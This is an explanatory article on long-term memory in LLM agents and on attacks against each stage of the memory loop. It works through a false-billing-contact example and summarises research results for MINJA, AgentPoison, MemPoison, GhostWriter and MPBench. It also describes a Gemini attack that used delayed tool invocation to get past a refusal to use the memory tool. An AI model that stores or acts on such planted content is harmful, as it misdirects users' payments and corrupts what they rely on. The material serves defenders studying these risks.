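# The write-manage-read loop in long-term agent memory and where each stage can be attacked

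## How an agent's long-term memory works and who can reach it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and generates text in reply. On its own, it keeps nothing from one request to the next. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a task over several steps. The agent's software sends the model a request, and the model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run another program, such as a mail search or a payment form. The software runs that program and returns the result to the model. A session is one continuous run of this exchange, such as a single chat or assigned job. Anything the model is to take into account must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

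An agent starts each session with a fresh context window, so if it works for the same company over months, it needs somewhere to keep what it has learned. Long-term memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. Each stored item, such as a fact, a note or a record of a past task, is a memory entry.

Developers add long-term memory to agents to improve task completion and reduce response times and costs. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions: task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context window alone replaced an active memory. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, compared their memory system with reprocessing the whole conversation for every question. They measured 91% lower response times at the 95th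 percentile and more than 90% lower token costs (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Their test conversations averaged about 26,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current model's context window, so these savings are little evidence of how the system handles histories too long to fit.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that if an agent resets after each task, its designer can reason about one task at a time. Such an agent is well behaved if the current input is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Once an agent carries information forward, an earlier session can make it misbehave in a later one that looks clean.

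### A message with a false billing contact

Suppose an assistant reads a company's mail and handles its invoices. It can open messages, save and search memory entries, send mail, and prepare payments for a clerk to approve. One Monday, an attacker sends a message that looks like a routine notice from a packaging supplier and gives the attacker's address as the new billing contact. When the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the message and, during that session, saves a memory entry with the new contact.

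Three weeks later, in a different session, a genuine invoice from the supplier does not match the order, and the clerk asks the assistant to sort it out. The assistant messages the billing contact stored in its memory, which is the attacker's. The attacker replies with fraudulent bank details, presented as a correction.

The payload is the content that an attacker wants the agent to store or act on. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into the store so that it influences later sessions. In a related technique, indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Attackers often combine the two by hiding an instruction that tells the agent to save something. But the billing message doesn't need to contain an instruction. If the assistant routinely saves supplier details, a plausible false statement is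 enough, and a filter that detects commands won't catch it.

### The loop of writing, managing and reading

Du describes agent memory with two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at that moment, $R$ is the function that reads from it, $g_t$ stands for the agent's current goals, and $\pi$ is the policy that picks the action, in practice usually an LLM with a prompt. After the action, the agent updates its memory:

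$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

where $o_t$ is feedback from the environment and $r_t$ is any signal of success or failure. The equations form a circle. What the agent does affects what it stores, and what it has stored affects what it does next. Du draws the consequence that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

In Du's definition, $x_t$ can be a user's message, a sensor reading or a tool's return value, so the clerk's request and the stranger's email enter the equations through the same symbol. The update function $U$ has no basis for treating them differently unless the builder records where each piece of content came from. An entry's provenance is the record of its origin and of the earlier entries it was derived from.

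$U$ does two jobs that are worth keeping apart. An older survey already does so: Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents*, define three operations. Writing turns raw observations into something to store, $m_t = W(\{a_t, o_t\})$. Management combines it with what is already there, $M_t = P(M_{t-1}, m_t)$. Reading picks out what is relevant to the context $c_{t+1}$ of the next action, $\hat{M}_t = R(M_t, c_{t+1})$. In Du's notation the update then becomes

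$$U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t) = P\big(M_t,\ W(x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)\big).$$

Du keeps a single function for the update but calls the whole process a "write-manage-read loop", and stresses that a well-designed $U$ not only appends but also summarises, removes duplicates, ranks, resolves contradictions and deletes. Separating $W$ from $P$ is useful to an auditor. $W$ handles only material from the current session, so a test can feed it a message and check the output. $P$ can access the whole store, so one bad message may also change entries that were correct before it arrived.

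Zhang and colleagues also distinguish two senses of memory. In the narrow sense, memory covers one complete attempt at a task, and the agent empties it when the attempt ends. In the broad sense, it carries information across attempts and tasks and includes outside knowledge. Long-term memory falls under the broad sense. However large a context window is, the tool results in it become long-term memory only if something copies them into a store that outlives the session.

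*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026; expanded version November 2026) divides the loop into six phases: Write, Store, Retrieve, Execute, Share & Propagate, and Forget & Rollback. They correspond to the three-part loop as follows.

| Part of the loop | Symbols | Phases in Lin and colleagues | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write stage | $W$ | Write | The assistant stores the false contact |
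| Manage stage | $P$ | Store, and the forgetting half of Forget & Rollback | The software merges the contact into the supplier's record |
| Read stage | $R$, then $\pi$ | Retrieve, Execute | A search returns the contact and the assistant writes to it |
| Several loops joined together | One agent's output becomes another's $x_t$ | Share & Propagate | A purchasing agent copies the contact from a shared store |
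| Repair from outside the loop | An earlier $M$ replaces the current one | The rollback half of Forget & Rollback | Staff restore the supplier's record from before the message |

Splitting the read stage into Retrieve and Execute helps with measurement, since an agent can retrieve a false entry without acting on it. Content can reach the write stage from explicit user instructions, summarised dialogue, other agents or observations of the environment.

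### How different systems store memory

Most designs rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search the memory, the software computes an embedding $e_q$ for the query, compares it with the embedding $e_i$ of each entry by cosine similarity,

$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|},$$

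and returns the $k$ entries with the highest scores. The score measures likeness of meaning. It contains no term for whether an entry is true or who supplied it.

Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their own agents, stores short facts extracted from conversations. In the 2025 design of Chhikara and colleagues, an LLM receives each new pair of messages, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and returns candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored entries, and the LLM picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing entry with it, delete an entry it contradicts, or do nothing.

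Many later papers attack or defend that version, but Mem0 now documents an algorithm that only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay, with their dates, and ranking at retrieval is supposed to favour the current one. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the change is rolling out automatically to all projects on the hosted service. The Mem0 change list adds that the system now gives equal weight to facts generated by the agent, such as its confirmation of an action. An auditor has to establish which version is running, because the old algorithm could have replaced the true billing contact with the false one at once, whereas the new one keeps both and ranks them whenever someone asks.

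*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that stores linked notes, like a card index. Each note holds the original content, a timestamp, an embedding, links to other notes, and keywords, tags and a contextual description written by an LLM. When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, and the LLM decides which of them to link. The LLM may then rewrite the neighbours' descriptions, keywords and tags, and each rewritten note replaces the old one. The paper presents note construction, linking and rewriting as three steps, but the released code does the last two in a single LLM call (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 2026), and reading involves no LLM call. The code is therefore the better guide for anyone who wants to log or intercept each step.

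Such notes help with some kinds of questions but not others. With GPT-4o-mini, Xu and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure of answer accuracy) of 45.85 on questions that combine several sessions, compared with 18.41 when the model received the full conversation. The notes also used fewer tokens, about 2,500 per question instead of about 16,900. On questions that have no answer in the conversation, the model scored higher with the full conversation (69.23) than with the notes (50.03).

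Other systems, such as the open-source library Graphiti, store a graph of relations. Chhikara and colleagues built a graph variant of Mem0. One LLM module picks out entities such as people, places and companies, and another connects them into triplets of source, relation and destination, for instance (supplier, has billing contact, address). The system matches each entity to an existing node if their embeddings are similar enough, and otherwise creates a new node. When a new relation conflicts with an old one, an LLM decides whether to mark the old one as invalid. The old relation stays in the graph so that the agent can still answer questions about the past. A search can start at the entities mentioned in a question and follow their edges, or it can compare the whole question with each triplet. The graph variant's overall score was only about 2% higher than that of plain Mem0.

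MemGPT, which its developers now call Letta, organises memory into tiers, an idea borrowed from computer operating systems. A small core always stays in the context window. According to Du's summary, the tiers below it are a searchable database of past exchanges and an archive indexed by embeddings. The LLM moves information between tiers itself, using tool calls that append to the core or search the archive. The same model therefore reads outside content and edits its own memory, so text that influences one task can also affect the other.

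The simplest design is a set of text files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads at the start of each session. The first is files named CLAUDE.md, which people write and which load in full from the working directory and the directories above it. The second is an automatic memory that Claude writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25KB of its index file, MEMORY.md, load at the start, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens more detailed topic files when it needs them. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both kinds as "context, not enforced configuration", so a rule in these files does not reliably block anything. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic has offered a comparable tool, in beta in late 2025, that lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a memory directory.

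Du points out that these designs also differ in who decides what to store, fetch and discard, which gets little discussion. Fixed rules, such as "summarise every ten turns", are predictable and easy to debug but ignore content. Letting an LLM decide through tool calls is flexible, but the results depend on how well the model follows instructions. A few research systems train the model to decide using reinforcement learning, which can find strategies that no one wrote down. Security testing gets harder as these decisions move from fixed rules to models, because reviewers can only sample a model's behaviour, whereas they can read a rule.

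### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

The two best-documented consumer products mix these approaches. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an "improved" memory, which continually updates a broad summary of relevant context, and the older saved memories, which are an explicit list of individual items. Some users can switch between them. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that ChatGPT uses past chats through a background process called "dreaming", which selects and curates information from them.

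The sources that ChatGPT's memory can draw on matter most for the invoice example. Depending on plan and region, they can include past chats, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI does not describe how ChatGPT weighs a stranger's email against the user's own words. ChatGPT may show the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI cautions that it may omit some of the factors that shaped the answer.

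Claude's memory consists of individual topics that it saves during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which a small number of organisations still use, instead keeps one summary of the user's chats outside projects, which it updates every 24 hours, and a separate summary for each project. On paid plans, Claude can also search the text of past chats, and each search appears as a tool call in the conversation. Anthropic excludes some information from memory even when the user asks for it, including government identity numbers and financial account numbers. That rule should keep out a false bank account number, but it may not keep out a false billing contact, which is not among the listed exclusions and resembles the "people and places in your work" that Claude is meant to remember. On Enterprise plans, the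 audit log shows when an owner switches memory on or off for the organisation, but it does not record members' edits to their own memories.

### Facts, records of experience and skills

Du borrows four categories of memory from cognitive psychology. Working memory is the contents of the context window, so it isn't part of long-term memory. The other three are episodic memory (records of particular events), semantic memory (general knowledge without the event it came from) and procedural memory (reusable routines).

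The invoice assistant could store a record of experience, a fact and a skill about one supplier. The record might be "On 3 March the clerk rejected an invoice because the order number was missing", and the fact might be "The supplier's billing contact is this address". A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can load and follow on later tasks, such as "when an invoice does not match its order, write to the billing contact, wait for corrected details, then prepare the payment". Skills can be text or code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores each verified routine as a runnable JavaScript program, with a description it can use to find the program again.

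Entries also move between categories. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three different days, after which the agent stores the general preference and no longer needs the three events. He considers this step fragile and hard to validate because it depends on developers' rules or on periodic summaries by an LLM. It also tends to remove detail that a later investigator would want. For example, "A message of unknown origin claimed that the contact had changed" may be reduced to the fact that the contact changed, which omits the unknown origin that would be a reason for caution.

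Different kinds of memory need different checks. A person can check a stored fact against the supplier's own records. A skill may combine several past runs, and Lin and colleagues note that how an auditor traces or corrects an entry depends on how it is represented. Ding and colleagues also consider what an entry may do. It can serve as evidence, express a preference, set a policy or work as an executable commitment. A wrong contact misleads the assistant when someone asks for it, but a skill whose procedure skips the clerk's check could affect every supplier.

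### Who can reach the store, and why they would want to

Published attacks require very different levels of access to the agent. Lin and colleagues group write-stage attacks by this requirement, and their examples fit a five-point scale.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can do | Invoice example | Case in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies outside content only | Places text where the agent will read it | Sends the message with the false contact | eTAMP, which manipulates a web page that the agent visits |
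| Ordinary user | Talks to the agent through its normal interface | A temporary worker tells the assistant that the contact has changed | MINJA, which needs only queries to the agent |
| User of a shared store | Writes to or reads from a store that serves other people too | Someone at another branch saves the false contact for everyone | MemLeak, in which pooled search returns another user's entries |
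| Can write to the document corpus | Adds or edits documents that the agent searches | An insider edits the supplier list on the shared drive | AgentPoison, which poisons a small part of a corpus |
| Has backend access | Changes the memory database or files directly | An intruder with an administrator's password edits the entry | The direct-backend setting of MemMorph |

An outsider needs no account, password or contact with the agent, so the attack in the top row is the easiest to carry out and the hardest to rule out for any assistant that reads mail. If each user's memory is properly separated, an ordinary user can mostly damage only entries that concern them alone. The danger rises sharply when users share a memory store, or when the agent turns what one user tells it into knowledge it applies to everyone.

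Small design choices can change where a system falls on the scale. Claude Code's automatic memory stays on one machine, but project CLAUDE.md files are shared with the whole team through version control, so anyone who can commit to the repository can put text in front of every teammate's agent. When an attacker has backend access, memory poisoning is mostly an ordinary database security problem. An intruder who can edit entries freely doesn't need to trick the write stage, so a high success rate in that setting is little help in estimating the risk from incoming mail. Lin and colleagues warn that success rates for these attacks are not directly comparable, because each study uses its own protocol and denominator. For example, AgentPoison reports a rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, but it assumes the attacker can already write to that corpus.

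Attackers also have different aims. Some want to corrupt the memory, as with the false contact. Some want to read it, since the assistant's entries reveal whom the company buys from and perhaps what it pays. Others want to make it unavailable, by filling it with junk or by getting correct entries deleted or outranked. These aims correspond to the classic security objectives of integrity, confidentiality and availability. Lin and colleagues add governance, meaning accountable control over what enters the memory, who may use it and how it leaves, and they treat it as applying across the other three.

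The same failures also occur without an attacker. A summariser authorised to edit the store can record a user's tentative remark as fact. Defences can also cause harm. A filter strict enough to stop every false supplier detail will probably block some true ones, and the clerk then loses useful memory just as if an attacker had deleted it.

### How a stored payload differs from a one-session injection

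If an agent has no long-term memory, an indirect prompt injection has to cause the harmful action in the same session in which the agent reads the malicious text. To attack a later session, the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again. If the agent does have long-term memory, the attacker needs only one successful write, because the agent then retrieves the stored text in any later session where it seems relevant, without further action by the attacker.

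However, the attack depends on a longer chain of conditions. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent stores the payload and the entry survives, $r$ the probability that a later session then retrieves it, and $a$ the probability that the agent then acts on it. The chance of success in any one later session is $w \cdot r \cdot a$, which can be far lower than any of its factors. For InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 76.6% when the system retrieved the poisoned entry, but 35.6% for retrieval and success together.

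The longer a malicious entry stays in the store, the more chances it has to cause harm. If each later session carries an independent chance $r \cdot a$ of harm, the probability of at least one harmful action over $n$ sessions is $1 - (1 - r a)^n$. With an illustrative value of 20% per session and one relevant session a month, the probability is about 93% over a year. Assuming independence is likely to overstate the risk, because an entry that ranks too low for a standard question will probably rank too low the next time as well, and a clerk who notices one odd reply may stop the attack. Still, a per-session rate that looks tolerable in a test can add up to a large risk if nobody removes the entry.

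The delay also splits the evidence across two sessions. A scanner that examines the assistant's session on Monday finds a plausible notice and no harmful action. Three weeks later, the clerk makes an honest request, and the assistant retrieves the false contact from its own memory. Lin and colleagues conclude that detection limited to a single turn cannot observe both the start and the end of such an attack. Ding and colleagues similarly note that filtering the current prompt does not help when the harmful content is already in memory.

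By then the original message may have been deleted, but deleting it does not undo the write. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory that came from it. Anthropic says that memory entries remain when a conversation is deleted, even if a retention period triggered the deletion, though under its newer set-up an organisation's custom retention period can also expire the entries. A company that clears its old mail and chats on schedule could therefore destroy the only evidence of where the billing contact came from and keep using the contact.

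## The write stage and how false content gets stored

The clerk has asked the invoice assistant only for a summary of Monday morning's mail, and nothing requires the assistant to save the false billing contact. For the contact to reach long-term memory, some event has to start a write, and some part of the system has to choose what to keep, put it into words and store it.

### From a message to a memory entry

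*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, the model that talks to the user also has a memory tool, which it calls when it judges that something is worth keeping. The paper's examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the other, the model only answers, and a separate program called a memory manager reviews the exchange and decides what to store, as in Mem0. The manager may run some time after the reply. By then the agent has already read the hostile text, so it is too late for a defence to intervene while the model is reading.

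They write the user's input as a pair $U = (q, d)$, where $q$ is the request and $d$ is any attached or linked content. The store then changes as follows:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

An outside attacker controls only $d$. The write function $W$ also takes the existing store $M$ as input, because what an agent already remembers can affect what it saves next.

Systems store the new entry in different forms. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, list summaries, extracted facts, verbatim text and trajectories (records of the steps that completed a task). The form determines how much information about the message's origin the entry keeps. Verbatim storage can keep the billing notice's sender line, which an extracted fact may omit.

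Finally, the software computes an embedding, adds any tags or links, and inserts the entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents typically have no check between the model deciding to save something and the software storing it.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues sort writes by what starts them and what determines their content. They arrive at four channels.

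The first channel is an explicit instruction in the context window to save a piece of information, which the agent saves as given. The clerk uses this channel when she tells the assistant to remember that a supplier wants order numbers on every message. An attacker uses it by putting a similar instruction in an email.

The second channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that accompany every request. Under a typical policy, the agent should save relevant or important information. Any incoming content can then trigger a write if the model judges that it qualifies. A supplier's new billing contact looks like the kind of detail the policy is meant to save.

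The third way content enters memory is compaction, in which the agent condenses its history and stores the result when the context window fills up or a session ends. What is kept depends on the compaction prompt and how the model summarises, and an attacker can repeat a claim until it looks important enough to keep.

In the fourth channel, the agent turns a finished task into a skill, prompted by something that happened during its work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user. If an attacker has slipped a step into the task, the agent can copy that step into the skill.

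The same content can enter memory through different channels. If the clerk asks the assistant to write up yesterday's work as a skill, Dash and colleagues count that as an explicit instruction, because her request started the write. An auditor who looks only at the finished skill can't tell which channel produced it.

### Nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable

Dash and colleagues then identify nine weaknesses in three layers.

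| Layer | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model has no firm boundary between instructions and data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model cannot reliably tell which source a piece of text came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
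| Architecture | Nothing validates an entry before storage | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | All sources share one context window | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | Outsiders can bring on compaction by supplying long content | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing inspects a new skill before storage | Skill creation |
| Architecture | Automatic refinement builds on a poisoned skill | Skill creation |

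These nine faults are related. Dash and colleagues describe the missing inspection of skills as structurally equivalent to the missing validation of other entries. The model's trouble with sources matters mainly because the architecture puts every source in the same context window. The table is a good checklist, but it doesn't rank the faults because the paper's experiments don't remove them one at a time.

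The table does show who could fix each problem. A team that builds on someone else's model can't retrain it to separate instructions from data, but the team can rewrite a vague policy on what to save in an afternoon. Checks on the write path take more engineering, but they are the only repair in the table that doesn't depend on a model following its instructions.

### Commands and plausible facts

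Some payloads order the agent to save something, while others only state information that the agent is likely to save. Dash and colleagues call the first kind strong-signal attacks because the raw text contains recognisable wording, such as an order to remember something or a claim about what the user always prefers. Weak-signal attacks contain no such wording. The false billing notice is a weak-signal attack, since its text could be identical to what the real supplier would send after changing its accounts department.

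Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases across six classes of attack, with 240 for the skill class and 600 for each of the other five. In each case the agent receives a task, such as handling a file or an email, and the payload is in the material it has to process. After the session, an LLM judge checks the store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent is then asked a related question in a new session to see whether its behaviour reflects the payload.

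The paper tests the cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The first two columns of figures below give the write success rate. The last two give the share of successful writes that later affected the agent's behaviour. The paper calls this share a retrieval success rate, although it measures more than retrieval.

| Attack class | Written, OpenClaw | Written, HERMES | Later followed, OpenClaw | Later followed, HERMES |
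|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.25% | 42.67% | 44.23% | 86.33% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 67.89% | 76.00% | 13.79% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim, aimed at compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% | 11.31% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 64.50% | 5.93% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 73.33% | 11.72% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | 58.33% | not applicable | 61.67% |
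| Average of the classes | 34.25% | 66.67% | 17.40% | 64.70% |

OpenClaw does not create skills in this way, but that does not explain the gap between the averages, because HERMES still averages 68.33% over the five classes that both agents faced. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the surrounding software and its prompts. Dash and colleagues point to HERMES's broader saving policy and to its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, which outside content easily reaches.

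The policy matters most when the payload contains no instructions. HERMES stored plausible facts almost eight times as often as OpenClaw did, whereas delayed commands succeeded at similar rates on both. An assistant with HERMES's policy would therefore probably save the billing notice, while one with OpenClaw's would probably ignore it.

In the first two rows, OpenClaw stored 18.25% of direct commands but 67.89% of commands set to trigger when the user agreed to something. This is probably because the user's "yes" makes the write look authorised, even though the user was answering a different question.

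A high write rate does not always lead to harm. Multiplying the written and followed rates for each class, then averaging, gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

The benchmark simplifies how email, Slack messages and web pages reach the agent. It pastes the payload into the prompt as a labelled block and tells the agent to treat that block as untrusted. An assistant that fetches its own mail gets no such warning unless its builder adds one, so the email results may understate the risk. The results also come from a single model, and tests on other models show that this limitation matters.

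### How an ordinary user can make the agent write the false record

Besides planting documents, an attacker with a normal account can inject records into an agent's memory just by sending it queries. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, which does this to agents that learn from their own past work. Such an agent stores each request with the reasoning it used to answer it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and follows them as worked examples.

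Suppose a temporary worker wants every question about the packaging supplier to return another company's details. He asks an ordinary question about the supplier and adds a false explanation of why the assistant should look under the other company's name. The assistant reasons from this explanation and stores a record of the exchange. He then asks similar questions, including less of the explanation each time, and the assistant retrieves its earlier records and imitates them. By the end, it makes the false substitution without the explanation, and the last record pairs a normal question with wrong reasoning that the assistant produced itself.

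When a clerk later asks about the supplier, the agent is likely to retrieve these records because the questions stored in them resemble hers. Her question contains no suspicious wording, so checking it for that won't help.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, in six combinations of agent, model and dataset. For each combination, they used nine pairs of terms, each with a victim term and its substitute. They submitted 10 or 15 attack questions per pair, then tested the agent with 10 or 30 new questions containing the victim term. On average, 98.2% of injection attempts succeeded, and 76.8% of the later questions produced the malicious reasoning.

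The first figure is how often the agent generated the false reasoning for an attack question. It only approximates the write success rate, because nobody checked the store afterwards. The difference is small for the medical and question-answering agents, which store every run. The shopping agent stores only runs that the user judges satisfactory, but in this attack the attacker is the user and makes that judgment.

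The test conditions also favoured the attack. The medical agent's memory began with only four harmless records, the other agents' memories began empty, and about a quarter of the questions that followed were attack questions. On one medical dataset, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the later success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the shopping agent's rate barely changed.

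MINJA needs a memory store shared by several users. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around separate memories for each user by hijacking an account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

The attack also complicates testing. Stored records enter the next session and influence the next write, since $W(U, M)$ takes the memory $M$ as an input. A test that sends one message to an assistant with an empty memory would miss an attack that builds up over several requests.

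### Why selective extraction does not filter out falsehoods

Many memory systems save only what an LLM extracts from a conversation, and they reword it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this hinders older attack methods. They tested A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem (the memory component of the LangChain toolkit) on a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Each memory held 2,000 harmless entries, and the attacker normally had one turn of conversation to add a poisoned one.

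MINJA's write success rate on Mem0 was 17% for the personal and medical agents and 53% for the financial one. AgentPoison, which attaches a trigger phrase to its payload so that later requests containing the phrase retrieve it, had rates of 57%, 7% and 1% for the same agents, in that order. Extraction disrupted both attacks. The LLM sometimes dropped AgentPoison's trigger phrase as noise or reworded it so that it no longer matched. It could also store the phrase and the payload as separate entries, so that a search found the phrase without the harmful content. With MINJA, the LLM lost parts of the reasoning chain.

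Wang and colleagues then designed MemPoison, an attack that exploits what extraction preserves. It joins the trigger phrase and payload in a single statement that makes sense as a whole, so the LLM is less likely to separate them. The phrase resembles a name, which summarisers tend to copy unchanged. They also adjusted the phrase so that requests containing it would match the poisoned entry and ordinary requests would not. Across the three memory systems and three agents, the attack stored both the phrase and the payload in 91% to 100% of attempts. Between 77% and 95% of later requests containing the phrase led to the attacker's answer.

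In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also submitted the malicious information without a trigger phrase, which is more relevant to the invoice case. The memory systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. Extraction selects for salience and coherence, and a false statement can have both. None of these entries was the top result for the test questions, which explains why the attackers wanted a trigger phrase. The false billing contact doesn't need one, because any clerk with a question about the supplier will mention the supplier.

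The choice of model can greatly change how often the attack stores its payload. In a separate test on Hermes, the agent that Dash and colleagues also used, the same model both answered the user and decided what to store. The attack wrote its payload in every attempt with four of the seven models, in 83% of attempts with GPT-5.4, and in 20% with Claude Opus 4.6. But when Claude Opus 4.6 only generated the answers and a separate memory mechanism did the writing, the rate was 92%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low figure to Claude's safety training, which can protect the store only if Claude helps decide what goes into it.

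### Trials with outside content

Torres and colleagues tested an attack they call GhostWriter on office assistants that handle email and calendars. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the invoice case, an attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker.

The researchers wrote 16 scenarios and ran each one five times on every combination of five memory systems and four models. That made 80 trials per combination and 1,600 in all for each of two payload styles. Payloads in one style gave orders, while those in the other described false facts or made polite requests. Before each scenario, the researchers reset the memory to a snapshot of a simulated five-day working week.

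With the descriptive style, the agents stored about 98% of the payloads, and about 60% later changed their behaviour. Most combinations stored 100% of the payloads. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, a system that stores trajectories, fell below that, because they transform the content before saving it.

The 98% figure and the 8.33% of MPBench's plausible facts that OpenClaw stored come from different designs. The GhostWriter assistants processed every incoming message into memory, so an attacker only needed the false detail to survive the rewording. OpenClaw first had to judge whether an item was worth saving. The 98% therefore applies to an assistant that records all its mail, and is weak evidence about one that saves selectively.

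Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as they did GhostWriter's payloads, but it affected at most 16.7% of later tasks, largely because the agents seldom retrieved it.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models. They paired documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, code and legal filings, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a supposed user preference, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as how the agent should use its tools. They searched automatically for a payload template that works with many documents and many false memories. They counted a write as successful only if the stored entry preserved the attacker's meaning.

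| Model | Own memory tool, conversation | Own memory tool, actions | Separate manager, conversation | Separate manager, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

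Wording made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 using its own tool, the same false memories placed inside a fabricated user review succeeded in 4.2% of the conversation cases, against 99.8% for the optimised template. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, the fabricated review alone reached 79.0%. A test that uses only poorly worded payloads can therefore make some models look almost immune.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' trial, a separate memory manager stored fewer false memories than the model's own memory tool did, for every model. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the two teams used different memory software, and the attack came through the chat in Wang and colleagues' trial but through a document in Pulipaka and colleagues'. Neither arrangement is safer in general, so builders have to test the one they use.

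GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues moved it from a ChatGPT-style set-up to ones modelled on Claude and Gemini. The set-ups differ in how they present documents, what the memory tool does and where they mark text as untrusted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also affects how resistant it is.

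To measure the later stages, they planted 400 of the false memories directly and opened new sessions, half on a related topic and half on an unrelated one. On related topics, a retrieval program returned the false memory in 90% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and type of goal, and the assistant then acted on it in 42% to 89%. On unrelated topics, retrieval fell to between 3% and 18%. For related topics, the combined success rate across all three stages was 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions.

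### Cases in real products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. This shows that the results carry over from a test set-up to the public websites. The figures don't estimate the usual success rate, because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment. That choice favoured high rates, especially for Claude.

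The best-documented single case is an attack on Google's Gemini, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally refused to use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and the memory tool seemed to be among them. Rehberger got around this by delaying the tool call. Text hidden in an uploaded document made Gemini add a request to its summary to save several invented facts if the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". The summary ended with a harmless question that invited that reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the write as something the user had requested.

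Afterwards, Gemini's list of saved information contained the invented facts, and Gemini repeated the false age when Rehberger asked how old he was. This attack is the delayed command from MPBench, carried out on a commercial product over a year before that benchmark appeared. Gemini showed a notice linking to the saved information whenever it used the memory tool, so an attentive user could have caught the false entries.

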